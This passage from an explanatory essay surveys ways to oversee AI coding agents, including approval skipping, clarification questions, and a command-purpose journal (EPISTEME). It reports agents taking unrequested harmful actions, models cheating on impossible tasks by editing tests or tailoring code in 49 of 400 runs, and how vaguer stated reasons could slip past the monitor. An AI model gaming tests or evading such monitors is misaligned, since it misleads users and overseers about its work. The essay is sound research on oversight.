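Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment, but the difference is in the same direction.

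Some systems reduce the number of approvals by learning from earlier ones. In a test of *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a programming agent checks in, a simulated user approved 95% of requests. The system inferred that this user wanted fewer interruptions and began to skip approval of low-risk plans, while still checking in about things like security-sensitive files. But approval rates alone are a poor guide to what people want, because a user may approve almost everything either because the agent is usually right or because they are too tired to read the requests. Skipping approvals saves time in the first case, but in the second it removes checks just when the user has stopped reading them.

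### Asking only about unresolved cases

It would be better to ask only when the record doesn't settle the matter. Zingrillo and colleagues tested whether COBRA could recognize such cases while writing its plan. It asked for clarification in 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked necessary information, and asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was complete.

The form of the user's answer affected whether COBRA could finish a task. In a follow-up without attacks, a simulated user either supplied the missing value, such as a delivery address, or told COBRA to use the one on file. COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks when given the value and none of 11 when told to use the one on file, though it stopped safely each time. Many people would naturally reply "use the one on file", so a system like this would have to accept that answer or explain why it needs the value itself.

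Seip and colleagues also put the questions at the start, using a classifier that sends back tasks such as "follow the instructions on screen" and asks the user to be more specific. This takes little of the user's attention and happens before the agent has read any outside text, but it can't help with the new database column or the withdrawn version. Claude Code's auto mode instead brings the user back during the work. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

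The main weakness of selective questions is that the system has to detect its own uncertainty. An agent that silently takes "the old test jobs" to mean everyone's jobs won't ask whose jobs the user meant. Yang and colleagues recommend clarification when the scope is uncertain but didn't measure how often it would be necessary, so nobody yet knows whether a day-long task would produce three questions or 50. The remaining questions will also be the difficult ones, which may keep people alert, but answering even a short list of them takes time and expertise.

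### Declaring the purpose of each command

The last response is to let the agent proceed but make it state what each command is for. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a system that runs a shell command only if the model gives a type and a reason. Three of the seven types commit the model to changing nothing (collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work), and the other four cover changes such as edits and clean-up.

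The system compares the project's files before and after each command. Suppose the agent declares that a command tests a hypothesis, but the command switches off a line in a test file. The comparison proves the declaration false, and the system records this in a journal that the agent can't edit.

The researchers tried this on 206 programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because the tests contradicted the specification. The correct response was to report the faulty test. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49 of them, either by changing the tests or by writing code tailored to the faulty ones. The journal exposed 44 of those 49 cases.

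That 90% reflects the models' candour more than the comparison with the files. In all 44 cases the model admitted the cheating in its stated reason, for instance by saying it was inserting the expected answers to pass the tests. The comparison caught only three runs, which the stated reasons had already exposed. It couldn't contradict any of the 33 runs with tailored code, because the models wrote that code with a file-editing tool, and the system itself assigns the type for that tool. A model that had learned to give vaguer reasons could have hidden most of the cheating.

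A declared purpose also isn't an intent record, because the agent writes it and the user never approves it. It can show that the agent described a command falsely, but even an accurate description doesn't show that the user wanted the command. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that having a model state its intent before each step did not reduce unauthorized actions.

Keeping the journal adds relatively little effort during the work, but most of its benefit depends on somebody reading the reasons afterwards. The system can refuse a command before it runs if the agent calls it read-only but its text would obviously change something. Other contradictions come to light only after the command has run. That is early enough for edits to an isolated copy of the payment code, which the developer can discard, but it would be too late for an e-mail to every customer about the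 upgrade.
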